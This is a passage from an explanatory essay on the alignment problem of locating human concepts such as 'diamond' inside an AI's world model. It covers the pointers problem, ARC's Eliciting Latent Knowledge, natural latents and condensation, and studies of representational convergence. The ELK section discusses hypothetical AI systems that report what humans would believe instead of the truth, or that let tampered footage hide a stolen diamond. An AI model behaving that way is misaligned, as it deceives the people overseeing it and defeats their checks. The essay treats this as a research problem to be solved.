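Programmers today know about quantum mechanics and wouldn't make this exact mistake, but Yudkowsky argues that the problem would appear long before any new physics was discovered. A practical AI would model an aeroplane in terms of wings for some purposes and atoms for others, and it would change how it represented diamonds whenever it found a more efficient way. Both he and Soares thought that researchers needed a theory of models with several levels, and in 2015 they knew of none.

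A correct translation also has to settle new questions. Carbon-14 has six protons and bonds as ordinary carbon does, but it has two extra neutrons. Someone who had only heard of atoms would never have decided whether it counts as carbon. Yudkowsky compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once people think of minds as having parts, they have to decide how to value a creature with some of the parts and not others. He writes that the question is whether we should care a lot about chimpanzees, not "How do we arbitrarily define the syllables per-son?" In 2008 he would have called it a disguised query. The page doesn't use that term or name his essays, but he applies the same analysis.

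The AI could ask its programmers about doubtful cases, as in the 2008 proposals, but it would first have to find the programmers in its model. If its goal describes them as made of carbon atoms, a change in its model of physics could leave it unable to identify either them or the diamonds. Soares suggested that an AI might keep its labelled examples and work out what the labels referred to again after each change of model. Yudkowsky suggested looking for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, or for objects bound to four others of the same kind. He also hoped that the right sort of model would already contain diamond as a natural category, which the programmers would only need to locate.

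Soares credited de Blanc with introducing the problem. He cited a 2011 paper by Yudkowsky on the complexity of human values, but none of the essays on words. His paper retells two stories that also appear in *Magical Categories*, about the tanks and the smiling faces, but he took them from the Dreyfus brothers and Hibbard.

### Staying close to the examples

Yudkowsky also proposed that a machine learning a goal from examples should stay close to them. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates this with a guessing game. You learn that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" is a simple rule that fits, but it includes −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹, which are unlike any of the examples. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" covers only nine numbers, and "primes from 3 to 19" covers seven. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is the narrowest rule, but it isn't simple and would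 never let you recognise a new member. A conservative learner looks for a fairly simple rule that admits as little as possible.

Suppose an AI has to make a burrito after seeing five burritos and five other things. The simplest rule that separates them probably doesn't mention poison, because none of the ten examples was poisonous. The programmers could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin as a bad example, but then they would have to think of ricin and radioactive iodine too. A conservative AI would make a sixth burrito much like the first five, which happened to be safe. It would also prefer to buy ingredients and cook them, since people usually make burritos that way, and would check with someone before assembling one from individual molecules.

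The method would rule out molecular smiley faces, because all the smiles in the examples were on human heads. Yudkowsky did not think this made the goal safe, because an AI limited to familiar methods might still give people heroin, and a powerful AI might find something dangerous inside even a narrow boundary.

Paul Christiano (2016), an alignment researcher, objected that the proposal conflated two situations. In the first, the AI has to extend the word "burrito" to new cases as its makers intended, and he saw no hope of guaranteeing that it would. In the second, the makers have a real test that could identify a burrito given enough time, and the AI earns rewards for passing it. An AI able to learn the concept "definitely a burrito" would then use it without special instruction, because doing so reliably earns the reward.

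The method doesn't avoid the diamond problem either. Two burritos can look identical even if only one is poisonous, so the boundary has to apply to the burritos in the AI's model rather than to pictures of them. The AI therefore needs a way to find burritos in its model, and to find them again after the model changes. The page's advice to prefer simple boundaries repeats a rule from the essays on words, though the page doesn't name them.

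### What a goal points to

De Blanc had considered one agent whose model of the world changes. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) considered a person and an AI that is trying to help, each with a different model. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, took the name from posts by Abram Demski.

In his opening example, an AI shows you pictures of possible worlds and asks you to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country you seldom hear about. You would hate this, but the pictures don't show it. When mass graves appear, they are mostly in news photographs, and you rank those worlds low, so the AI may conclude that you prefer genocides to stay out of the news.

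You care about the people, and people are latent variables in your model of the world, meaning that you never observe them directly but infer them from light and sound. If u stands for your values and X for everything in your model, you choose the action a that gives the highest expected value:

E[ u(X) | a ]

Someone who buys a diamond ring wants the stone to be diamond, even if she could never tell it from a good fake. An AI that maximises her estimate of how well her wishes are met can sell her the fake. To satisfy the wishes themselves, it needs to know what "diamond" in her model of the world corresponds to in reality.

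Sometimes nothing in the AI's improved model corresponds to what a person values. For example, a person may value the happiness of ghosts, but a more accurate model won't contain any ghosts. Observing people's actions doesn't reveal everything they value either, because people act on their estimates, and their actions don't show how much they value the people whom those actions never affect. Wentworth concludes that an AI using the human's model will predict badly, while a better model may not contain the things the human values.

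Wentworth didn't think this was true of every concept. Trees share a pattern that helps anyone predict one tree from another, so he expected that even an alien could recognise what "tree" refers to. This is close to Yudkowsky's account of clusters, but Wentworth didn't cite it. He did ask what an agent's "algorithm feels like from the inside", which echoes "feels from the inside" in Yudkowsky's 2008 essay on whether an object is really a blegg. A commenter also thought the pointers problem was close to things Yudkowsky had written in the sequences, but didn't say which.

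A later reviewer called the problem important but not very new, and very similar to the one de Blanc had described. The reviewer suggested treating the human's model as a loose outline that more detailed models can fill in, each with its own map back to the outline. The AI could then apply the old goal to any of them. This would work for diamonds, since both nuclear and quantum physics fill in the picture of atoms, but it would not help with a model that leaves out the thing someone values.

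### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned the problem into one about training. They imagine an AI that runs a high-security vault and protects a diamond from thieves. Its predictor uses camera footage and a planned sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The AI searches for plans whose predicted footage looks good to people.

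Some plans will be too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake, or make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there. The predictor must contain some information about what happened, or it could not have predicted the false picture, and the problem is to extract that information.

The obvious method is to train a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People supply the correct answers in cases they understand, and the reporter is meant to then answer truthfully in cases they don't. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce: a direct translator, which works out what the predictor's calculations imply about the diamond, and a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the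 footage.

| What happens to the diamond | Footage | Label in training | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stays in place | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tampers clumsily | Obvious trick | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tampers perfectly | Diamond | None | No | Yes |

The first three rows give no reason to prefer either reporter. Yudkowsky's table of smiles had the same structure, but it did not show that a machine would choose a bad rule. Christiano and colleagues make a stronger argument because they name a particular bad rule, the human simulator, and give a reason a machine might learn it, since people's beliefs produced the labels. If a labeller makes a mistake, the human simulator repeats it and scores better than the honest reporter.

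"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" tests ideas through a game in which one side proposes a training method and the other looks for any case where it fails. For example, one side could propose that the person who labels the footage also secretly tamper with the camera, and so know the truth. The other could object that a reporter that reasons with human concepts as well as anyone could would catch every trick a human can think of, but would still miss one that relies on physics humans don't understand.

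Another idea was to prefer the simpler reporter. A human simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world, while a translator needs only a mapping from each human concept to its representation in the predictor. If the predictor records what is at each position in space, finding the diamond is easy. If it uses quarks or concepts that nobody has named, the translation may be very long. The simulator stays the same length however strange the predictor becomes, so beyond some point it is simpler than the translator.

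Christiano and colleagues thought a clean shift from one physics to another, such as from atoms to quarks, was a useful illustration but unlikely to happen. They worried more about AI systems whose thinking doesn't divide into anything people would recognise as concepts. They also limited themselves to questions with clear answers, such as whether swapping the diamond for a fake is theft, and set aside the case of a thief who replaces its atoms one at a time over many years. Their problem therefore leaves out doubtful cases such as carbon-14 and the chimpanzee.

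The report gives researchers at MIRI significant credit, says its authors knew of no earlier account of the problem than de Blanc's paper, and treats Wentworth's problem as essentially the same. They thought de Blanc's maps would fail in the worst case in much the same way as their own proposals. They discuss a later piece by Yudkowsky about machines that learn from human judgements, but not his essays on words. The 2008 essays are therefore connected to this work mainly through Yudkowsky and the people around him, whereas the later papers cite one another.

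### After 2021

Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard. ARC held a contest for proposals, and one entry described in its *ELK prize results* would reward a reporter for responding to the difference between two worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen. A human simulator sees no difference between them. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the same vault example and tries to distinguish predictions of a safe diamond from predictions of a hacked camera by how the model arrives at them. The research group EleutherAI studied the question in trained models. Its *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* observes that people usually find out what a model knows by asking it in some way, which doesn't guarantee a true answer.

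Other researchers worked on the doubtful cases that ARC had set aside. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an AI safety podcast interview, describes attempts to extend a concept sensibly when the world turns out to be different, as physicists did with "mass" after relativity. Rao Pärnpuu, a philosophy student at the University of Tartu, had connected the problem with older debates in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016). Those debates were about whether one theory can reduce to another and whether rival theories share enough concepts to be translated into each other.

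As of late 2026, there is no accepted general method for finding a human concept inside whatever model an AI might learn, and the worst-case version of ARC's problem remains open. Writers on LessWrong still treat the problem as unsolved, and an August 2026 post on open problems in alignment links to *The Pointers Problem*. Much of the research has moved from hypothetical agents with unlimited computing power to language models, which researchers can inspect and test.

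In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth explained a different research plan, based on the idea that many different minds would arrive at the same concepts. If that is true of "diamond", an AI that learned nuclear physics would still have a use for the concept, and the translation its programmers need would be short.

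## The natural abstraction hypothesis and its mathematics, from 2020

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) divides the hypothesis into three claims, which it calls abstractability, convergence and human-compatibility. Wentworth had been working on the idea since about 2020.

Abstractability is the claim that the physical world has short summaries. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but someone predicting the rest of the gearbox needs only one number, the gear's angle of rotation. Wentworth thinks that in most systems, the information relevant far away fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself. Convergence is the claim that many kinds of mind learn roughly the same summaries. Human-compatibility is the claim that people's everyday concepts, such as trees and cars, are summaries of this kind.

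The world might have short summaries that people don't use, or so many equally good ones that no two minds would choose the same one. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) gives the example of one mind that tracks a gear's speed and temperature and another that tracks only a weighted sum of the two. If every weighting worked equally well, minds could choose from a continuous range of summaries, so the hypothesis also requires the good summaries to be fairly distinct. A reader of *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* similarly distinguished useful abstractions from unique ones, and thought that alignment would become much easier only if the abstractions were unique. The reader doubted that they were, because scientists often hold competing theories of the same thing.

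### Pointing an AI at a concept

If "diamond" is a natural abstraction, any AI with a good enough model of the world will have an equivalent concept. Programmers who want the AI to make diamonds would still have to locate the concept in its model, but not define it from scratch.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) treat the way babies learn words as some evidence for convergence. A baby can learn a word from a handful of examples, even though Yudkowsky's tennis calculation showed that so few examples leave a vast number of possible concepts. The baby must therefore have narrowed down the candidates before hearing the word, and in much the same way as the adults who use it. In 2008, Shane Legg had expected much the same of a superintelligence. But babies and adults have the same kind of brain, so their agreement is only weak evidence about machines.

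Even if an AI shares people's concepts, they may not know which of its concepts they have found. "Good" may be a natural abstraction, but so may "looks good to people", and an AI trained on human judgements could learn either. The human simulator in ARC's vault example similarly reported what a person would believe instead of what was true. Wentworth has put the chance that the hypothesis is true and covers the things people care about at 85 per cent or more. He is less sure that human values are themselves a natural abstraction.

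### The telephone theorem

*The Telephone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) uses the game of Telephone, in which people whisper a message down a line, to explain which facts about a system can matter far away from it.

Even a small error rate eventually destroys almost all the information about the original message. Suppose the message is the result of a fair coin flip, and each player passes on the wrong result 1 per cent of the time. The mutual information between the original message and the current one is 0.92 bits after one step, 0.56 bits after ten and 0.013 bits after a hundred.

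Wentworth first shows that the mutual information with the original message must level off. It never rises, because a player can't know more about the original message than the previous player passed on, and it can't fall below zero. Once it levels off, the players pass on nearly all the information that is left. He then shows that players can conserve information perfectly only through a deterministic constraint, meaning that some function of each message always equals some function of the next. For example, if every player gets the words wrong but keeps the number of words the same, the last player will still know how long the original message was.

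Physical systems have long chains of this kind. Heat from a toaster reaches a distant thermometer through many layers of air. In a sealed box of gas, the state at each moment depends on the state just before it. Collisions soon scramble the molecules' positions, but their total energy, their number and the volume of the box stay the same. Physicists describe a gas by these quantities or equivalent ones, such as temperature and pressure. Wentworth believes that most human concepts are likewise summaries of the information that survives at a distance.

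The constraint only has to become exact in the long run. Suppose you cut two pieces of string to match a third, throw the original away, cut two more to match each of those, and so on. Each cut has an independent random error of about 1 mm. No single piece reliably preserves the original length, but the average length of the current pieces changes less at each round because the errors increasingly cancel out. The variance of the average's error is 0.5 mm² after one round and 0.75 mm² after two, and never exceeds 1 mm².

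One reader objected that the theorem is close to a tautology. It proves that a chain cannot keep losing information forever, but the summary it supplies is just the listener's probability distribution over the original message. Every system has such a summary, and nothing in the proof makes it simple. Chan and colleagues, who proved a formal version of the theorem, made the related complaint that it applies only at infinite distance. Most of the concepts people use are useful only over limited distances. The speed of a gear, for example, matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise wipes it out long before it could matter in another galaxy.

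### Natural latents

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell later replaced the chain with a definition that works for finite systems. A natural latent is a latent variable, Λ, that satisfies two conditions. The parts of the system must be independent of one another given Λ, which Wentworth and Lorell call mediation. Anyone must also be able to recover Λ from each part alone, which they call redundancy. For a system with two parts, X₁ and X₂, the conditions are:

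P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

In Yudkowsky's example, two numbers, X and Y, are either both odd or both even. Whether they are odd or even happens to satisfy both conditions for a natural latent exactly, because it accounts for the whole link between the numbers and you can tell it from either one alone.

Mediation requires a variable to contain enough information, while redundancy limits how much it can contain. X itself satisfies mediation, because once you know X, you can't learn anything more about Y from it. But X contains too much information to satisfy redundancy, since you can't recover X from Y. A variable that never changes satisfies redundancy but contains too little information to explain why X and Y are linked.

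Temperature is a more realistic example. In a gas at equilibrium, a thermometer in any sizeable region gives nearly the same reading, and once you know the temperature, knowing how molecules move in one region barely helps you predict how they move in a distant one. Some systems don't have even an approximate natural latent. For example, three flips of a coin with an unknown bias are independent given the bias, but you can't work out the bias from a single flip.

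### What two agents have to share

The main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who may have completely different concepts. They must agree on how to divide some piece of the world into two parts, and must assign the same probabilities to everything they could observe in those parts. Each must also have latent variables that fully explain why the parts are linked. If Alice's latent is natural, any such latents Bob has will determine its value.

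In the proof, Bob's latents explain the link between X₁ and X₂, so X₁ and X₂ are independent given those latents. Alice can calculate her latent from either X₁ or X₂ and always gets the same answer. Given Bob's latents, her two calculations are therefore independent yet always agree, which is possible only if Bob's latents determine the answer.

Wentworth and Lorell also show that Alice can't get this guarantee with any other kind of latent. Bob might use X₁ as his latent, since it trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice's latent must be recoverable from X₁ alone. Bob might equally use X₂, so Alice's latent must also be recoverable from X₂ alone. Together these requirements are the redundancy condition.

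Under the theorem, Bob's model must contain enough information to work out Alice's concept, but Bob need not have a separate concept that matches it. If Bob's latent is also natural, each latent determines the other, so the two carry the same information.

Small failures of the conditions do limited damage. One can measure in bits how far X₁ and X₂ are from being independent given Bob's latents, and how uncertain Alice's latent remains after someone has seen only one part. If these errors are ε₁ and ε₂, then:

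uncertainty about Alice's latent, given Bob's ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂

The 2025 theorem partly answers de Blanc's problem of an agent whose model changes. Suppose someone can tell from either half of a stone what the whole stone is made of, and nothing else links the halves. Any later physics that makes the same predictions about both halves, and explains the link between them, must still determine what the stone is made of. In *A correspondence theorem*, Wentworth had already looked for parts of a model that would have counterparts in any future theory. That result applied exactly where the model made deterministic predictions about how observable quantities were related. The 2025 theorem allows some error, but it doesn't apply if the new physics changes the predictions.

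### A coin seen through two batches

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example in which someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. At first, every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The batches are independent given the bias, so it satisfies mediation exactly. Each batch also reveals the bias quite precisely, with a standard error of at most:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016

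However, the bias is a number with infinitely many digits, and no batch is enough to determine them all, so the remaining uncertainty about its exact value, measured in bits, is infinite. Wentworth and Lorell therefore use the median of a batch, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. Someone who has seen only one batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias then has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority, and the actual figure is about 0.04 bits.

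The majority is easy to recover, but it accounts for less than one bit of the information the two batches share, which is about 3.9 bits by a normal approximation. A finer summary, such as which tenth of the range from 0 to 1 contains a batch's proportion of heads, accounts for more of it but is harder to recover.

| Summary | Bits the batches still share once it is known | Uncertainty about it after seeing only the other batch |
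|---|---|---|
| Majority in one batch | 2.9 | 0.06 bits |
| Proportion of heads in one batch, by tenths | 1.0 | 0.44 bits |
| Exact bias of the coin | 0 | No limit |

The bias is therefore only loosely a natural latent, and anyone using the theorem has to decide how coarsely to round the bias. More flips would make any given rounding easier to recover, but the batches would also share information about finer digits.

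### What is new since 2008

Yudkowsky had already described a good category as one that makes an object's features independent of one another, which is the same idea as the mediation condition. The redundancy condition is new, and the categories in his essays often don't meet it. In the earlier factory example, where 95 per cent of bleggs and 5 per cent of rubes are blue, someone who sees only an object's colour still has 0.29 bits of uncertainty about whether it is a blegg or a rube.

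Grouping three independent features, each as reliable as colour, lowers the average uncertainty about the category to 0.04 bits. So if you divide a blegg's features into two groups of three, the category is nearly a natural latent for the two groups. Many everyday categories are similar. You can recognise a dog by its face, its bark or its genes, and each method gives nearly the same answer.

The redundancy condition also bears on how to measure distance in thingspace, a question a reader asked Yudkowsky in 2008. Wentworth and Lorell, who use the phrase "clusters in thingspace", argue that the choice of dimensions matters less if many different sets of features produce the same clusters. For example, a robin and a sparrow should fall in the same cluster whether one compares their genes or their bones.

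A reader objected that someone who knows to look at fur and barking must already know what dogs are like. Part of this circularity is harmless. A standard clustering program starts with a guess at the cluster centres, assigns each animal to the nearest one, recalculates the centres and repeats until nothing changes. Clusters and their members are defined in terms of each other, but the program usually settles on one of a few answers. Someone still has to supply the list of features, though redundancy makes that choice less important.

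Other writers have connected the two bodies of work. Zack Davis linked to Wentworth's announcement in two of his 2021 posts about dolphins and fish. In *A summary of Condensation*, Gillen and Chiang (2026) offer the clusters of thingspace as one rough picture of what a concept is. The paper on natural latents cites none of Yudkowsky's essays. It starts from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's point that two models can make the same predictions yet have completely different internal structures. The evidence of the essays' influence is therefore in the informal writing about the theory, and the paper shows only a resemblance.

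The new theory also applies to things that people invent. Someone could fill the gap between minivans and pickup trucks by building thousands of vehicles with intermediate shapes, but describing the existing ones differently would not fill it. People can also change laws, but an alien who studied the courts would have to learn the laws that people enforce. The theory does not settle the dispute between Davis and Alexander, which was about the purposes a category may serve.

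### What the mathematics leaves out

Chan and colleagues considered abstractions important for alignment but found large gaps in the theory. One gap is that whether information counts as redundant can depend on the choice of variables. Suppose two particles of equal mass on a line are always on the same side of zero. Either particle's position shows which side they are on, so that information is redundant. But physicists often describe two particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them. Particles at 2 and 3 have a centre of 2.5 and a distance of 1, while particles at −3 and −2 have a centre of −2.5 and the same distance. In these variables, only the centre shows which side the particles are on, so the information is no longer redundant.

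The 2025 theorem avoids this problem by assuming that Alice and Bob divide the world in the same way. That is a big assumption if Bob is an AI with unfamiliar concepts, because understanding a system may largely consist of choosing how to divide it into parts.

Another gap is that information theory ignores how hard something is to compute. Chan and colleagues give the example of a code that is easy to apply but practically impossible to reverse. The coded message contains all the information in the original, but nobody can read it. The theorem guarantees that Alice's concept is a function of Bob's latents, but this function might be just as hard to compute, so the guarantee may not help people who want to find "diamond" inside an AI.

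The mathematics also doesn't prove that brains or neural networks will learn natural latents, though Wentworth and Lorell give reasonable intuitive arguments for expecting it. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains how the parts are linked, so it should suit a mind with limited memory. It is also the largest summary that can be worked out from any one part, so it should suit a mind that can't rely on seeing any particular part.

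Chan and colleagues also thought Wentworth had overstated his results. He had written in 2021 that the claim about short summaries was "basically proven", though his theorems didn't address how many dimensions a summary needs. Wentworth agreed that he had been overexcited. He said examples from physics had led him to assume that deterministic constraints were simple, which might not be true in general.

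The critics also worried that there had been no major experiments nearly two years after Wentworth announced his plan. He had hoped to build an "abstraction thermometer", a program that would find the abstractions in any environment and display them in a standard form. He could then have run it on the real world to check whether it found trees and cars. Nate Soares reviewed the work in the same month, March 2023. He credited Wentworth with good intuitions but thought that Wentworth claimed too much for the technical ideas, which Soares found disappointing whenever he looked at them closely.

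The 2025 paper addresses some of these complaints with complete proofs that cover finite systems and approximate cases. Another difficulty is that some facts about a system can't be learned from any small part of it. A single atom doesn't show whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, so "dog" is not a natural latent over atoms. Larger pieces often work, since a fragment of DNA can identify the animal, but they would not work for a precisely built machine whose state depended on the arrangement of all its parts. Wentworth and Lorell have been looking for a weaker condition, which would require the concept to be identifiable from most random samples of the parts but not from every individual part.

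### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat developed a different approach in a 2025 paper on what he calls condensation. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the field has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains Eisenstat's theory with the example of an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions from a known list, and a clerk answers them from a set of notebooks. Each notebook has tags showing which questions it helps to answer, and the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. Ordinary compression would make the whole set of notebooks as short as possible, even if the clerk then had to unpack all of it to answer one question. Condensation instead aims to reduce the total amount of text the clerk fetches for each visitor, which favors putting information shared by several questions in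 its own notebook.

*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin flip determines whether the topic is animals or tools. Someone then writes three words, choosing each at random from "cat" and "dog" if the topic is animals, or from "hammer" and "saw" if it is tools. The topic is one bit of information, and each word choice adds one more. The table shows how many bits it takes to answer different questions about the words.

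| Question | Lowest possible cost | Each word stored in full | Topic stored once for all three words | Topic shared only by words 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is word 1? | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| What are words 1 and 2? | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| What are words 2 and 3? | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| What are all three? | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the library that stores the topic once, with tags for all three words, requires the least reading for every question. Eisenstat proved that if two libraries do this for the same data, their concepts correspond. For any set of questions, the notebooks tagged with at least those questions together contain the same information in both libraries. He also proved a version for libraries that come close to the minimum amount of reading.

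The topic in this example is also a natural latent, because each word reveals it and the words are independent once it is known. Gillen and Chiang showed how to turn a natural latent into a condensation, with one notebook for the latent and another for each part. They also showed that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's result. Condensation can describe several levels at once. In their own example, points on a graph form four clusters in two larger groups, and all four clusters have the same shape. A good library has a notebook for each cluster's centre, one for each group's centre and one for the common shape.

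According to Demski, Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's theory relies too much on there being a universally correct way to describe the world, and Eisenstat is more interested in what different minds have in common. Demski points out that the mathematics of condensation still determines a correct set of concepts whenever its conditions hold.

Those conditions can fail, and some data have no condensation that is even nearly perfect. The theory also leaves out how hard the clerk has to think after fetching the notebooks, the same gap that Chan and colleagues found in Wentworth's work. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* describes another problem, which arises when the notebooks contain actual strings of digits. Suppose the data are 1,000 random binary digits, about 70 per cent of them ones. Good compression would shorten them to about 881 digits, but a library with a separate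 notebook for each digit needs at least 1,000, because each notebook must hold at least one. Adding a shared notebook that records the 70 per cent would not reduce the total.

*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) sets out what remained to be done. In one example, there are many biased dice, each observation is the sum of a few rolls, and each die contributes to many observations. If the dice contribute to sufficiently different sets of observations, any two good sets of latent variables should match one to one. Eisenstat calls this example rather artificial and would like better ones.

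He also considers a random walk, in which someone takes a long series of steps to the left or right. One person might summarise it by the walker's position halfway along, then at points roughly midway through each half, and so on. Another might use slightly different points. Neither summary is wrong, but no position in one exactly matches a position in the other, and each can only be roughly predicted from a few positions in the other summary. A picture of a tree raises a similar difficulty, because a viewer may need to see a branch to judge the shape of the whole tree, in which case the concepts of the branch and the tree overlap. If many human concepts are like this, an AI's concepts might correspond to them only in small groups, and translating between them would take more than a list of matching words.

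Kirchner also calculated the costs for features taken from small language models. He did not test Eisenstat's central prediction, that two separately learned sets of features with low enough costs will contain the same concepts.

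## Do trained networks and people form the same categories?

The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that different minds will arrive at much the same concepts. Researchers can test a similar claim in neural networks, which turn each picture or piece of text into a long list of numbers called an embedding. The numbers fix a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so every trained network has something like its own thingspace. Researchers can compare two networks by checking which items are close together in each network's space. They can't compare the embeddings number by number, because the fifth number in one network has no particular connection with the fifth number in the other.

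### Counting shared neighbours

The mutual nearest-neighbour score measures how often two networks place the same items close together. Suppose both networks process the same 1,024 pictures. For a picture of a dolphin, you list the ten other pictures that each network places closest to it. If the two lists share four pictures, the dolphin's score is 0.4. The overall score is the average over all the pictures. It is 1 if the two lists always match, and about 0.01 by chance if the networks are unrelated. The method can also compare a network trained only on pictures with one trained only on text. You give the pictures to one and their captions to the other, then check whether neighbouring pictures have neighbouring captions.

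*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argued that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks resembled one another more closely than the weaker ones did. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models about captioned pictures from Wikipedia. But the agreement score reached only 0.16, meaning that fewer than two in ten of an item's nearest neighbours were the same in both models. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

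They expected convergence because few representations can serve many tasks at once, and because larger networks are better at finding the best one and tend to prefer simple solutions. They also showed mathematically what the networks might converge on. In an idealised world, a network that learns which observations tend to occur together will give two observations, a and b, this similarity:

similarity = log [ P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ] + a constant

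Yudkowsky's essays used the same ratio to judge whether "wiggin" was a useful word. The resemblance doesn't show influence, since the ratio is a standard quantity in information theory. If every event had exactly one picture and one description, a network trained on pictures and one trained on text would learn the same similarities. Huh and colleagues tested this with colours by working out which colours occur together in photographs and which colour words occur together in text. Both gave roughly the arrangement of colours that people perceive.

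Real pictures and descriptions don't match perfectly. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that words may not capture the experience of a total solar eclipse, and that "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to draw. More detailed captions did raise the agreement between language and vision models.

### Better controls

Some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why larger networks can look more alike than smaller ones even when they aren't. Many measures give higher scores to networks with longer embeddings, even when the embeddings are unrelated. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks are more likely to score high by chance.

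To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, repeated the whole comparison many times, and found a threshold that shuffled data would rarely exceed. They then rescaled the real score:

corrected score = (raw score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

With a threshold of 0.4, for example, a raw score of 0.5 falls to 0.17, and any score below 0.4 counts as zero.

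They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One popular measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the overall geometry of two sets of embeddings. Before the correction, CKA scores correlated at 0.86 with the language models' capability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are becoming more similar in which items they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them.

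*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives another reason to distrust high CKA scores. It reports that untrained language models, with random weights, scored higher than trained ones, so much of the similarity must have come from the design of the networks.

Counting shared neighbours has its own problem, because an item's nearest neighbours depend on what else is in the collection. If a collection contains only a few cars, the closest match to a car will probably be another car in both networks. If it contains millions of pictures, the closest match in a vision model may be a car in the same pose, while the closest match in a language model is a caption about the same make of car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by enlarging the collection.

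| Collection | Score with ten neighbours | Score with one neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 captioned pictures | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million captioned pictures | 0.008 | 0.001 |

Scores between two vision models or two language models stayed much higher, at 0.35 to 0.62, so the size of the collection alone had not made agreement impossible. The agreement between vision and language also remained stable when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 per cent of the collection as neighbours, about the same proportion as the earlier ten out of 1,024. They concluded that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. Longer captions narrowed the gap, but stopped helping at 100 to 250 words. The upward trend also did not continue with newer language models when Koepke and colleagues ranked them by tests of reasoning and knowledge.

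You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, defended a broader kind of convergence. They joined all the items in each network's space using links with the shortest possible total length, then compared which items were linked. Vision and language models agreed on these links well beyond chance, and larger models generally agreed more. When they also required the distances to match, agreement fell sharply. In one version of the test, a 1 per cent difference in length cut a link's weight by almost two thirds, and only about 6 per cent of the original score remained. Any stricter test lowers the score, but the advantage of larger models faded too. They used the same 1,024 captioned pictures as the earlier studies, so their results may also depend on having so few items to choose from.

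Comparisons between language models give similar results. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports strong agreement on the overall arrangement of sentences and weaker agreement on which sentences are close neighbours. This seems to contradict Gröger's result, but the two studies compared different kinds of model and used different measures.

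The evidence therefore suggests that trained networks and people form similar broad categories. Whether that is enough depends on the AI's task. A network can easily distinguish diamonds from dolphins, as people do, but an AI that guards a diamond has to distinguish it from a good fake.

### Translating without a dictionary

If two networks arrange texts in the same way, a system should be able to translate between their embeddings without examples of matching texts. Jha, Zhang and colleagues did this with a system called vec2vec in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). They gave it a million embeddings from one text model and a million embeddings of different passages from another. It learned to convert both kinds into a common form, and then into either model's format.

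Jha and colleagues trained the translation to meet several requirements. Translated embeddings had to be hard to distinguish from real ones, as judged by a second network trained to tell them apart. Translating an embedding there and back had to return it almost unchanged. Texts with similar embeddings before translation had to have similar embeddings afterwards. Because training was unstable, they ran it several times and kept the best result.

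They tested the translations on new passages by comparing each translation with 8,192 real embeddings from the target model, one of which came from the same passage. The correct embedding was the closest match 82 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of models. The average cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, was between 0.74 and 0.92, out of a maximum of 1.

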